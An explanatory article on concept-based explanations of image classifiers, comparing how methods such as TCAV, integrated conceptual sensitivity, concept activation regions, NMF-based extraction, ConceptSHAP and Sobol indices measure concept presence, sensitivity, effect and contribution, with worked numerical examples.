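# Concept Relevance and Concept Importance in Explanations of Neural Networks

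## Concepts in hidden layers, and four ways a concept can matter

Concept-based explanations describe a neural network's predictions through properties that people can recognise in its inputs, such as fur, stripes or wheels. They belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable, and researchers have developed most of them on image classifiers. These methods locate a concept inside the network and then give it a number for how much it matters to the output. Researchers call this number the concept's "importance" or "relevance", more or less interchangeably, but the numbers can measure different things. One may measure how strongly the network detects a concept, and another how quickly the output would change if there were slightly more of it, so the same concept can rank first by one measure and last by the other.

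### From the image to the answer

A neural network is a chain of layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's *activation* for that input.

In a convolutional network, the usual kind in this literature, a filter applies one small set of weights at every position of the image, and the map of its outputs is a *channel*. A hidden layer with F channels turns an image into a block of H × W × F numbers (height, width, channels), so every position has F activations. The network ends by computing a raw score for each class, the *logit*, and converting these scores into probabilities. The *gradient* of a logit with respect to a layer gives, for each number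 in that layer, the rate at which the logit changes when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed.

To study a hidden layer, we split the model at that layer and write it as f = g∘h, where h maps an input x to the activations a = h(x) and g maps those activations to the output. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole account of the field on this split. Whether the layer registers grass in a photograph depends only on h, but the grass's effect on the output also depends on g.

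### Heat maps and catalogues

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heat map, which colours each pixel by its weight in one prediction but does not describe the hidden layers. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows what such a map leaves out. A network that estimates people's ages placed three faces in the groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three heat maps highlighted the region around the eyes. The maps show where the decisive pixels are but not what the network found there, which the paper's analysis identified as large irides in the child and heavy wrinkles in the oldest face. Heat maps of bird photographs had the same limitation, almost always highlighting the head or upper body, whichever bird was in the picture.

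A catalogue of learned features has the opposite gap, because it shows what a network can detect but not which features played a part when the network labelled a particular photograph. For example, the search tool in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes a phrase and returns the neurons that have learned something close to it, finely enough to separate "dog snout" from "cat snout". Identifying the concepts that played a part in a prediction requires giving each concept a score tied to that prediction. Before anyone can do that, they have to decide what in the layer counts as a concept.

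### Channels, directions, subspaces

The simplest choice is to treat a single channel as a concept. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, Achtibat and colleagues identify channel 274 of one late layer with "fur". A channel is easy to find and read off, but training does not force a network to keep one concept per channel. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that looking at single units can be too simple, because networks spread information across many of them.

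A *direction* allows for that. It is a vector with one weight per channel, and the amount of the concept in an input is how far the activations extend along it. A concept activation vector is a direction that an analyst fits to examples with and without the concept. Concept extraction finds directions automatically by factorising or clustering activations.

A *subspace*, which several directions span together, is more general still. Lush grass, dry grass and blurred grass might fill a plane in activation space rather than a line. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) treats a channel as a direction that lies along an axis, and a direction as a subspace of dimension one. Vielhaben and colleagues report that they need far fewer subspaces than directions to account for a given fraction of a model's predictions. However, a subspace doesn't directly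 give a single number for how much grass is present, so they use the length of the part of the activation vector that belongs to the subspace. The definition by Kůr and colleagues uses one function to pick out the concept's representation, which may be many numbers, and a second to turn it into a degree of presence between 0 and 1.

### The grass behind the St Bernard

After extracting a concept, we still need to estimate how much it matters to the network's prediction. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) explains why with the example of a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn. Grass may be essential for describing the network's activations, since it fills so much of the image, yet not matter for the label "St Bernard". Extraction methods look for concepts that reconstruct the activations well, so they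 will find the grass, and a person who sees it on the list may wrongly conclude that the network uses it to identify the breed.

An example with invented numbers shows how four quantities differ here. Suppose the hidden layer represents two concepts, grass with a value of 5 and the dog's muzzle with a value of 2, and g computes the St Bernard logit as 1 + 3 × muzzle + 0 × grass. The logit is then 7.

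*Presence* is the activation itself: 5 for grass, 2 for the muzzle. Ranked this way, grass wins.

*Sensitivity* is how fast the logit changes when the concept increases slightly, that is, the derivative of g along the concept. It is 3 for the muzzle and 0 for grass.

Measuring the *effect of change* requires actually changing the concept, usually by a large amount. Setting the muzzle to zero and running g again lowers the logit from 7 to 1, an effect of 6. Doing the same with the grass leaves the logit at 7.

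*Contribution* is the part of the logit credited to each concept relative to a baseline, the output for some reference state. If the baseline is the logit with neither concept present (1), the muzzle contributes 6 and the grass 0. The baseline and the contributions add up to the logit (1 + 6 + 0 = 7), a property called *completeness*.

The last two quantities agree in this case only because g is a weighted sum. Suppose instead that the logit is 7 if the layer detects the muzzle, the brown-and-white coat, or both. On a photograph with both, removing either one alone leaves the logit at 7, so each has an effect of zero (and a sensitivity of zero). But contributions must still account for the 6 points between the baseline and the output, so at least one of the two concepts must have a positive contribution.

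Contributions also depend on the baseline. In the weighted sum, suppose the average photograph in the dataset has a muzzle value of 1.5. The muzzle then contributes 1.5 measured against that average, compared with 6 measured against zero. Both figures are correct for their baselines. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list all-zero inputs, population means and blurred images among the references in common use, and ask authors to report which one they chose. They also caution that most attribution scores do not estimate what would happen if someone intervened on a feature in the world, and should not be read as if they did. For example, setting "grass" to zero inside a layer tests how g responds to that change, not how the network would respond to a photograph of the same dog on a pavement.

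### Do real networks pull them apart?

They do, at least for presence. Achtibat and colleagues looked at a group of filters in VGG-16 that all respond to buttons and keys and have similar activation maps on the same images. They then computed relevance, a kind of contribution that comes from passing the logit backwards through the network layer by layer and dividing it at each step among the units that produced it. For the class "remote control", two filters for round buttons received mostly positive relevance, a filter for keyboard layouts received negative relevance, and a fourth received none despite being active. For "laptop computer" the signs were almost reversed. An activation is the same whichever class one asks about, so it could not have shown this. (The example does not prove that the relevance values are right, only that activations carry different information.)

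Evidence from interventions supports the same conclusion. To test whether a concept is present in a layer, analysts often train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the concept off the layer's activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a probe can succeed even if later layers never use what it reads, or by relying on something merely correlated with the concept. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a direct check by Elazar and colleagues, who deleted a property from a network's representations and measured how the network's behaviour changed, with the deletion of randomly chosen directions as a control. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

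The clearest demonstration that sensitivity and contribution differ uses ordinary input variables rather than concepts. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. Because they knew the equations, they could work out from the physics, independently of the network, what a correct sensitivity and attribution (their word for contribution) should look like. The two kinds of method measured different quantities, and neither was an approximation of the other. The result should carry over to concepts, since Fel and colleagues obtain concept scores by applying the same methods to the concept amounts instead of the pixels, but this is an inference from three variables to a layer with hundreds of channels.

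### One photograph or the whole class

A score is *local* if it concerns one prediction and *global* if it concerns a class or the model as a whole. Concept bottleneck models use a weighted sum much like the one above. The network first computes a value for each named concept, and a final layer then weights those values to produce the class scores. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) defines a concept's global importance as the weight linking it to a class, and its local importance as that weight multiplied by the concept's value in a given image. The paper calls it misleading to rank concepts by their values alone, which is the same mistake as in the grass example.

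Most models have no such weight, so a global score has to summarise local ones, and how to summarise them is a further choice. *ConSim* (2025) takes the maximum over the inputs that the model assigns to the class. With an average, a concept that raises the logit in half the images and lowers it by the same amount in the other half would score zero, even though it changed the logit in every image.

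Fel and colleagues keep more detail by recording how often each concept is the most important one for a class and how often the classifier is right when it is. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly. The local scores helped explain individual errors, such as an orange that the network mistook for a lemon because of its peel.

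### "Relevance" and "importance"

Readers can't infer any of these distinctions from whether a paper uses the word "relevance" or "importance". Achtibat and colleagues, whose method has "relevance" in its name, interpret a channel's relevance as "quantifying the importance" of its concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes TCAV as a measure of how "relevant" a concept is, then refers to the concept's importance. TCAV counts how often a class's logit would rise with slightly more of the concept. Lee and colleagues write "concept relevance scores" in one place and "importance score" in another, citing largely the same papers. Vielhaben and colleagues divide the logit into parts and use both words for them.

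Even a single term can cover different measurements. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) groups TCAV, gradient scores and Sobol indices (which divide up the variance of the output) under "importance". *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) derives "concept importance" from the classifier's loss, and a score near 1.0 means that the concept contributes nothing. A TCAV score of 1.0 means that a small step toward the concept would raise the logit for every example of the class. A reader who assumed the two scores were equivalent would therefore mistake a concept that contributes nothing for an important one. *MACE* (2020) uses "concept relevance" for a contribution that an added layer learns from the original network's predictions.

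Here, *concept importance* means a score obtained by differentiating the output with respect to a concept or by changing the concept, often summarised over a class. *Concept relevance* means the signed share of one prediction that propagation rules assign to a concept. Contribution is the wider term. It includes the "relevance" scores of Vielhaben and colleagues and of *MACE*, which don't count as concept relevance here because no propagation rule produces them.

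## Importance as sensitivity to a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), and much of the later work on concept importance builds on this method. Its central idea is that a person should choose a concept and then test whether the score of a class responds to it. For example, TCAV can measure how quickly the logit for "zebra" would rise if a hidden layer represented slightly more stripes.

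### The case for choosing the concept

People who examine a model often suspect a specific problem. A doctor may wonder whether a network grades an eye disease by the wrong lesions, and an auditor may wonder whether it uses race. A heat map can't directly show either. It also covers only one image, so anyone who wants a conclusion about a whole class has to judge many maps by eye. Automatic extraction, covered in the next section, may not return race as a concept even if race affects the output.

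With TCAV, the doctor or auditor can test the suspicion directly. Defining a concept takes only a set of example pictures (in one case, 30 from an image search). Neither the pictures nor the concept has to come from the network's training data, and the network doesn't have to be retrained or modified. The method produces a single number for the whole class, along with a significance test that may not support the suspicion. Kim and colleagues applied it to two standard image classifiers and found that red mattered to "fire engine" and stripes to "zebra", as one would hope. They also found that "female" mattered to "apron" and race to "ping-pong ball", although neither gender nor race was among the labels the networks had learned.

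Kim and colleagues tested a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4 and often graded level 1 cases as level 2. They found that a kind of aneurysm typical of level 2 had a fairly high score at level 1, which fits the error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. Choosing this test required knowledge of the grading criteria.

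The test is limited to concepts that somebody thought of. Yeh and colleagues point out that several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the main one remains undiscovered.

### From example pictures to a score

Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". We collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the network and record the activations at one hidden layer. We then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier learns one weight for each activation in the layer, and its decision boundary is the flat surface where the weighted sum of activations equals a threshold. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this surface (its *normal*) and points towards the striped examples. Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer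 into one list of numbers, so their CAV has a separate weight for every channel at every position.

The classifier's accuracy on new pictures shows whether the layer encodes the concept in a form a linear classifier can detect. In Kim and colleagues' networks, colours were easy to detect at every layer, while objects and people became easier to detect in later layers. But the rest of the network may not use the information the classifier detects, so the next step is to measure how the output responds to the concept.

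For each zebra photograph x, we compute the sensitivity

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

where h(x) is again the layer's activations and ∇g is the gradient of the zebra logit. The dot means that we multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. In a layer with only two numbers, a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) give 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a small step along the CAV raises the logit by about the length of the step. This is the *directional derivative* of the logit along the concept.

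The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If 90 out of 100 have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9.

A classifier will also find a boundary around a meaningless "concept", such as a random set of pictures, so Kim and colleagues test the score. They repeat the procedure with new random examples, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test, so they discarded it.

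The paper tests a concept's scores against 0.5, but the published code compares them with the scores of CAVs trained on random pictures. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) noticed this difference in *Best of both worlds* and followed the code after consulting the method's creators. The choice matters because a random direction doesn't have to score 0.5. In the last hidden layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every image and any single direction scores either 0 or 1. A fixed set of meaningless pictures could therefore score 1 in every run and pass a test against 0.5. Comparing it with other random sets, which would score 0 or 1 just as consistently, makes such a false positive much less likely.

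### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. They trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. Without noise, the caption always named the right class; at 30% noise, a random word replaced it in 30% of the pictures. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested each network on pictures without captions, where its accuracy should stay high only if it relied on the picture.

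For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high in each. For cucumbers, both reliance on the picture and the TCAV score increased with the noise.

The researchers then showed heat maps from two of these networks to 50 people, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. People answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is evidence against relying on heat maps for such questions, but the participants never saw TCAV scores, so it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV.

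### What a count of signs discards

TCAV records whether each sensitivity is positive and ignores its size. Suppose 90 zebra photographs have a sensitivity of 0.001 and ten have a sensitivity of −5. The TCAV score is 0.9, even though the average sensitivity is about −0.5.

Schrouff and colleagues showed that this can make an unused concept look important. They trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. It was less sensitive to colour than to orientation, but TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the three layers.

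Averaging the sensitivities would take their size into account, but a derivative still only describes the effect of small changes to the current activations. In the St Bernard example from the previous section, suppose that each unit of muzzle adds 3 points to the logit until the muzzle value reaches 2, after which the logit stays at 7. For a photograph with a muzzle value of 5, the sensitivity is zero because slightly more muzzle doesn't change the logit, even though removing the muzzle would lower the logit from 7 to 1.

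*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by following the gradient all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The contribution of input feature i to an output F is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the first factor is the feature's change from baseline to input. For the muzzle, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 3 for the first two fifths of the line and 0 for the rest, an average of 1.2. Multiplying this by the change of 5 gives 6, and adding the baseline output of 1 gives the logit of 7. Integrated gradients therefore satisfies completeness.

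Schrouff and colleagues extend integrated gradients to concepts. Their *integrated conceptual sensitivity* (ICS) multiplies the change in activations along the CAV, from the baseline to the image, by the average sensitivity to the CAV along that path. Each image gets a score with a size and a sign, and the class score is the average over its images. If the baseline differs from the image only in having less of the concept, ICS equals the difference between the model's outputs for the two, which is the effect of changing the concept. Unlike integrated gradients, ICS does not satisfy completeness.

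In the network that classified bars by orientation, ICS gave colour a score close to zero. For the class "basketball" in a standard image classifier, TCAV gave a score of 1 to the ball, hoop, floor and jersey, and high scores to perceived gender (0.85) and race (0.91). ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of meaningless directions. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this result does not prove the model is unbiased.

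ICS depends on the choice of baseline, like any contribution, and it also needs good CAVs. A concept scored higher in a network trained to predict it than in one whose task did not require it, but this difference fell from 45% to 15% when the researchers cut the number of example pictures from 30 per activation in the layer to 0.1.

### Scores that change from run to run

Counting signs also makes the score unstable. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) repeatedly trained CAVs with different random examples on image, tabular, text, and image-text models. As the number of random examples grew, the variance of the CAVs fell roughly in inverse proportion, but the variance of the TCAV scores stayed about the same in most settings.

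Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. If a concept has no effect on an image's logit, the estimated sensitivity will fall slightly above or below zero by chance. Using more random examples shrinks the error but doesn't make either sign more likely, so the image still counts toward the score in some runs and not in others. They therefore advise dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, since the variance then falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

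Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, recommend the opposite, which is to train one CAV on all the examples and stop counting signs. They divide each image's sensitivity by the standard deviation due to the choice of examples, then use the cumulative normal distribution to convert the result into a number between 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a sensitivity of 0.1 counts as 0.69 instead of 1, and a sensitivity of −0.1 counts as 0.31 instead of 0. If the errors are normally distributed and all sensitivities are equally likely beforehand, these numbers are the probabilities that the true sensitivity is positive. They tested the method on photographs of birds, redrawing the examples 250 times in each setting. The standard score consistently varied the most, while the ranking of concepts hardly changed.

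The two recommendations are compatible. Averaging over runs helps anyone who keeps the sign count, while Schnoor and colleagues replace the sign count with their own score. Their score measures confidence in the direction of a concept's effect, not its size. As the number of examples grows, the standard deviation shrinks, and even a tiny positive sensitivity eventually counts as nearly 1. Measuring the size of the effect requires something like ICS.

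### Graded and scattered concepts

A standard CAV sorts examples into two groups, with the concept and without it, but many medical concepts vary by degree. For example, a pathologist can measure the average area of cell nuclei in a tissue sample, and labeling each sample's nuclei only as "large" or "small" would discard most of that information.

In 2018, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller proposed *regression concept vectors* for such cases, working with networks that detect cancer in tissue images. They fit a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activations, and replace the CAV with the direction in which the predicted measurement rises fastest. The sensitivity is again the directional derivative of the output. To summarise it over many images, they divide the mean sensitivity by its standard deviation and multiply the result by R², the share of the measurement's variation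 that the regression accounts for. A concept that the layer encodes poorly therefore gets a low score even if the output is sensitive to the fitted direction. The sign of the score shows whether larger nuclei raise or lower the output.

Regression still assumes that the concept follows a straight line through activation space. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains why it may not. For example, to classify tigers, lions, cows and zebras accurately, a network has to arrange its last hidden layer so that flat boundaries separate the four classes, but it doesn't have to put the two striped animals on the same side of one boundary. Tigers and zebras could sit in opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows in the other two, and then no linear classifier could separate striped animals from unstriped ones.

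Crabbé and van der Schaar instead represent a concept as a region. They use a kernel, a function that measures how close two sets of activations are, to build a classifier whose boundary can curve around several clusters at once. The concept activation region is the set of activations that this classifier labels as having the concept. A curved boundary has no single normal, so there is no CAV to differentiate along. Their TCAR score is instead the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

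Unlike TCAV, TCAR measures a concept's presence, because it depends on where the activations lie and not on how the output responds to them. Grass could therefore score close to 1 for St Bernards photographed on lawns. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their class-level explanations match human concept annotations better than those from CAVs, which is good evidence that the regions capture the concepts.

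### The examples define the concept

One objection to the whole approach is that the result depends on which pictures the analyst collects. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a network that recognises scenes. They trained CAVs for 32 concepts on two *probe datasets*, the labelled image collections that supply the concept examples.

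Both sets of CAVs recognised their concepts well. Given one image with the concept and one without, they ranked the pair correctly about nine times out of ten. But the two CAVs for the same concept usually pointed in very different directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". The researchers suspect that this is because the image collections differ. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. The researchers did not compare the TCAV scores, but there is little reason to expect the scores to agree when the directions differ this much.

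They also found that many concepts are harder for a classifier to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, the explanation for "bathroom" was "toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub, screen door", and each of these concepts was harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network is worse at recognising bathtubs than bathrooms, it is difficult to argue that it recognises bathrooms by first recognising bathtubs.

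A defender of TCAV can reply that the results should depend on the examples, since a person uses them to specify what "dog" means. A network that recognises scenes may represent dogs on sofas and dogs in fields as different concepts. On this view, analysts should choose the examples more carefully. Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves recommend probe data that resemble the network's training data. Analysts can also check what a CAV has captured by sorting other images by their similarity to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes this way with a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest.

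This reply works only if analysts treat the examples as part of the result. A score for "stripes" is a score for stripes as they appear in one collection, compared with the random pictures in another, so two people who use the same word may be testing different things. Even with carefully chosen examples, a vector may partly encode something other than the intended concept. In the bird experiment, some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector for an attribute may partly encode the species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. The share of images with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two vectors, and more data would not resolve this. Wenkmann and Garreau cite 2025 work by Nicolson and colleagues, who found that a CAV can change with where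 the concept appears in the image and can mix in related concepts.

### The direction that separates and the direction that encodes

A second objection would apply even with perfect examples. A linear classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates two groups. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that this direction can differ from the one in which the activations move when the concept appears.

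For example, suppose a layer has two units. Stripes add 1 to the first unit and don't change the second, while the photograph's brightness adds the same amount to both. The classifier can separate striped from unstriped images perfectly by subtracting the second unit from the first, because that cancels the brightness. Its normal therefore points along (1, −1), although stripes move the activations along (1, 0). If the logit is the first unit plus twice the second, adding stripes raises it by 1, but moving along the classifier's normal changes it by 1 − 2 = −1 (about −0.7 after scaling the normal to length 1). The TCAV score would be 0, even though the concept raises the logit on every image.

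Pahde and colleagues propose *pattern-based CAVs* as the remedy. They predict each activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. When the label is either "present" or "absent", the CAV is the average activations with the concept minus the average activations without it. In the example, brightness averages out and the result is (1, 0).

They tested both kinds of vector on networks with known concepts, such as a timestamp they had added to some photographs of skin cancer. Pattern-based CAVs lay closer to the true direction in every layer of VGG-16. This result partly follows from the test's design, because the "true" direction was itself the difference between activations with and without the concept. A test with artificial birds is more informative. Each species had one defining part, and all the other parts varied at random, so a successful network had to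 use the defining part. With pattern-based CAVs, the TCAV score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, compared with only one network for classifier-based CAVs.

The researchers also used the vectors to retrain networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp, by penalising sensitivity along the CAV. In VGG-16, a pattern-based CAV reduced the timestamp's share of the relevance in the input image from 62% to 26%, while the best classifier-based CAV reduced it only to 54%. Neither kind made much difference in the other two networks.

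The classifier can be defended on two grounds. It remains the better tool for deciding whether a concept is present in an image, as Pahde and colleagues accept, because that task calls for separation. The problem may also be small in practice. Wenkmann and Garreau found that different ways of computing CAVs gave very similar vectors, though they had no ground truth to compare them with. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the activations before training, which many analysts skip, brings the classifier's direction closer to the true one, though the two still differ.

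For measuring sensitivity, the difference of averages still looks like the better default. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for a separate reason, which is that it gives the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing. But it captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of pictures. If the striped examples happen to contain more grass than the random ones, grass becomes part of "stripes", so the choice of examples still matters just as much.

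## Importance as the effect of changing a concept

TCAV measures how the output responds to a small step towards a concept that a person has chosen. Other methods extract concepts from the network's own activations, so nobody has to choose a concept such as stripes or collect pictures of it. They then score each concept by varying it over a wide range or removing it, which can reveal effects that a derivative at the current activations misses.

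*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) describes ACE, an early method that chooses concepts automatically but still uses TCAV to score them. ACE takes images of one class and cuts each into segments of neighbouring pixels. It runs every segment through the network separately, groups the segments whose activations lie close together, and discards the outliers in each group. Each group is a concept, and its segments serve as the example pictures for TCAV.

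A segment doesn't fill the network's input, so ACE resizes it and fills the rest with a constant value. Fel, Picard and colleagues argue in *CRAFT* (2023) that this filler can bias the explanation. Their method uses crops instead, because modern networks already train on crops. It also selects images by the network's predicted class rather than their true label, so the extracted concepts cover the network's mistakes too.

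### Extraction as dictionary learning

Fel and colleagues showed that ACE, CRAFT and similar methods all solve versions of one problem, *dictionary learning*. Let A be a table with one row per image (or crop) and one column per activation in the layer. We look for two smaller tables, U and V, such that

A ≈ UVᵀ

V is the dictionary, and each of its columns is a concept direction. Each row u of U gives the amount of each concept in one image. All the methods fit U and V by minimising the sum of squared differences between A and UVᵀ, but under different constraints.

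For example, a layer might have three activations, a grass direction of (1, 0, 1) and a muzzle direction of (0, 2, 1). A photograph of a St Bernard that produces the activations (5, 4, 7) contains 5 units of grass and 2 of muzzle, because 5 × (1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 2, 1) = (5, 4, 7).

In *k-means* clustering, which ACE uses, each row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Every segment therefore belongs to exactly one concept, and its reconstruction is the average of its cluster. This average stays close to activations that the network produces, but a segment showing both grass and muzzle must be assigned to one or the other.

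*Principal component analysis* (PCA) allows any mixture of concepts, in positive or negative amounts, but requires the directions to be perpendicular. For a given number of directions, it achieves the lowest possible reconstruction error, but it could not return the two directions in the example because they are not perpendicular. It also finds the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss a dog's head if every image in the class contains one. Its reconstructions may also include negative activations, which many networks never produce because their nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

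*Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) requires every number in U and V to be zero or positive. Concepts can then only add to one another, so they tend to correspond to parts of a scene. CRAFT uses NMF, as does an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE). ICE factorises the channels as maps, whereas CRAFT first averages each channel over the crop. Fel, Picard and colleagues argue that ICE therefore treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. But this depends on the layout of A. If every position in the map has its own row, both patches of grass can share one direction.

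A *sparse autoencoder* computes U with a neural network and allows only a limited number of concepts to be active for each input. CRAFT solves a small optimisation problem to find u for a new image, while a trained autoencoder computes it directly.

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF, but not sparse autoencoders, on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are their results for the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier:

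| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of concept amounts equal to zero (higher means fewer concepts per image) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in concepts between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance of reconstructions from real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

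NMF is never the worst of the three, and Fel and colleagues recommend it as a compromise. But even the lowest reconstruction error is more than half the size of the activations, so the concepts leave out a sizeable part of what the layer encodes.

The measures generally favoured late layers. By that stage, however, a network has merged much of what distinguishes images of the same class, so an extracted concept may be an unclear mixture. To address this, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

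### Concept scores as attribution methods

As the grass behind the St Bernard showed, extracting a concept doesn't establish that the network uses it. To find out, Fel and colleagues pass the reconstructed activations through the rest of the network:

y = g(uVᵀ)

The output y is now a function of the concept amounts in u, just as a classifier's output is a function of its input pixels. Any attribution method that scores pixels can therefore score concepts. For example, the gradient of y with respect to the amount of concept i is the gradient of g multiplied by the direction of that concept, which is the directional derivative that TCAV uses. Fel and colleagues noted that earlier methods used only this gradient and Sobol indices. They derived seven more scores from existing pixel methods and proved that four of these are optimal on certain removal tests in the last hidden layer.

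Yeh and colleagues had already matched several concept scores to pixel methods in this way. Fel and colleagues' claim to unify "all modern concept-based explainability methods" is too broad, because a score fits the framework only if we can compute it from u, V and g. TCAR doesn't fit, because it counts the images inside a concept's region without using g. Scores that require a new image don't fit either, because they also depend on h, the part of the network before the split.

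### Occlusion, Shapley values and Sobol indices

*Occlusion* sets the amount of one concept to zero and measures how far the output falls. It needs only one image and one change, and it keeps the sign: a positive score means that the concept was raising the logit. But it overlooks concepts that can substitute for each other. Recall the network whose St Bernard logit is 7 if it detects the muzzle, the coat, or both. One way to write this is

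y = 1 + 6(m + c − mc)

where m and c are the fractions of the muzzle and coat that we leave in place. Removing either one leaves the logit at 7, so occlusion gives both concepts a score of zero.

*Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, deal with this by adding the concepts one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. The muzzle adds 6 if it comes before the coat and 0 if it comes after, so it scores 3. The coat also scores 3, and together they account for the whole increase from 1 to 7. Shapley values of a logit also keep the sign, so a concept that lowers the logit on average gets a negative score.

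*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adapted Shapley values to concepts in a method called ConceptSHAP. It replaces the logit with a *completeness score*, η, which measures how much of the network's accuracy a set of concepts can reproduce. (This is a different property from contributions adding up to the output.) To compute η, analysts train a mapping from the concept amounts back to the layer's activations, run g on the result and compare accuracies:

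η(S) = (accuracy using the concepts in S − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

If guessing is right 10% of the time, the network 90% and the concepts 70%, then η is 0.75. The score of concept i, out of m concepts, is

sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other concepts, and |S| is the number of concepts in the set. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the concepts in S come before concept i. The scores add up to η for the full set. A per-class version uses the completeness score for one class.

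Yeh and colleagues show why sets of concepts matter with an example in which a model's output depends on whether an odd or even number of m independent features is present. Someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the output, so η stays at 0 until the last feature is added and raises it to 1. Each feature comes last in 1/m of the orderings, so each scores 1/m.

Unlike Shapley values of a logit, ConceptSHAP scores don't show whether a concept counts for or against a class. Extra information can't make the best possible mapping less accurate, so no score is negative except through estimation error. A concept that counts against a class can therefore score as highly as one that counts in its favour. The method also takes a lot of compute, because ten concepts form 1,024 sets and an exact calculation requires a trained mapping for nearly every one.

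CRAFT uses *total Sobol indices*, a tool from sensitivity analysis. Fel, Picard and colleagues chose them because a network's gradients are noisy, especially in layers far from the output. They multiply each concept amount by its own random number between 0 and 1, compute the output and repeat this many times. The index for concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(y | all multipliers except i)] / Var(y)

To compute the numerator, we hold the other multipliers fixed, measure how much y varies as multiplier i changes, and average the result over many settings of the others. The denominator is the total variance of y. In the example above, the muzzle and the coat each score 4/7, or about 0.57. The two scores add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the concepts.

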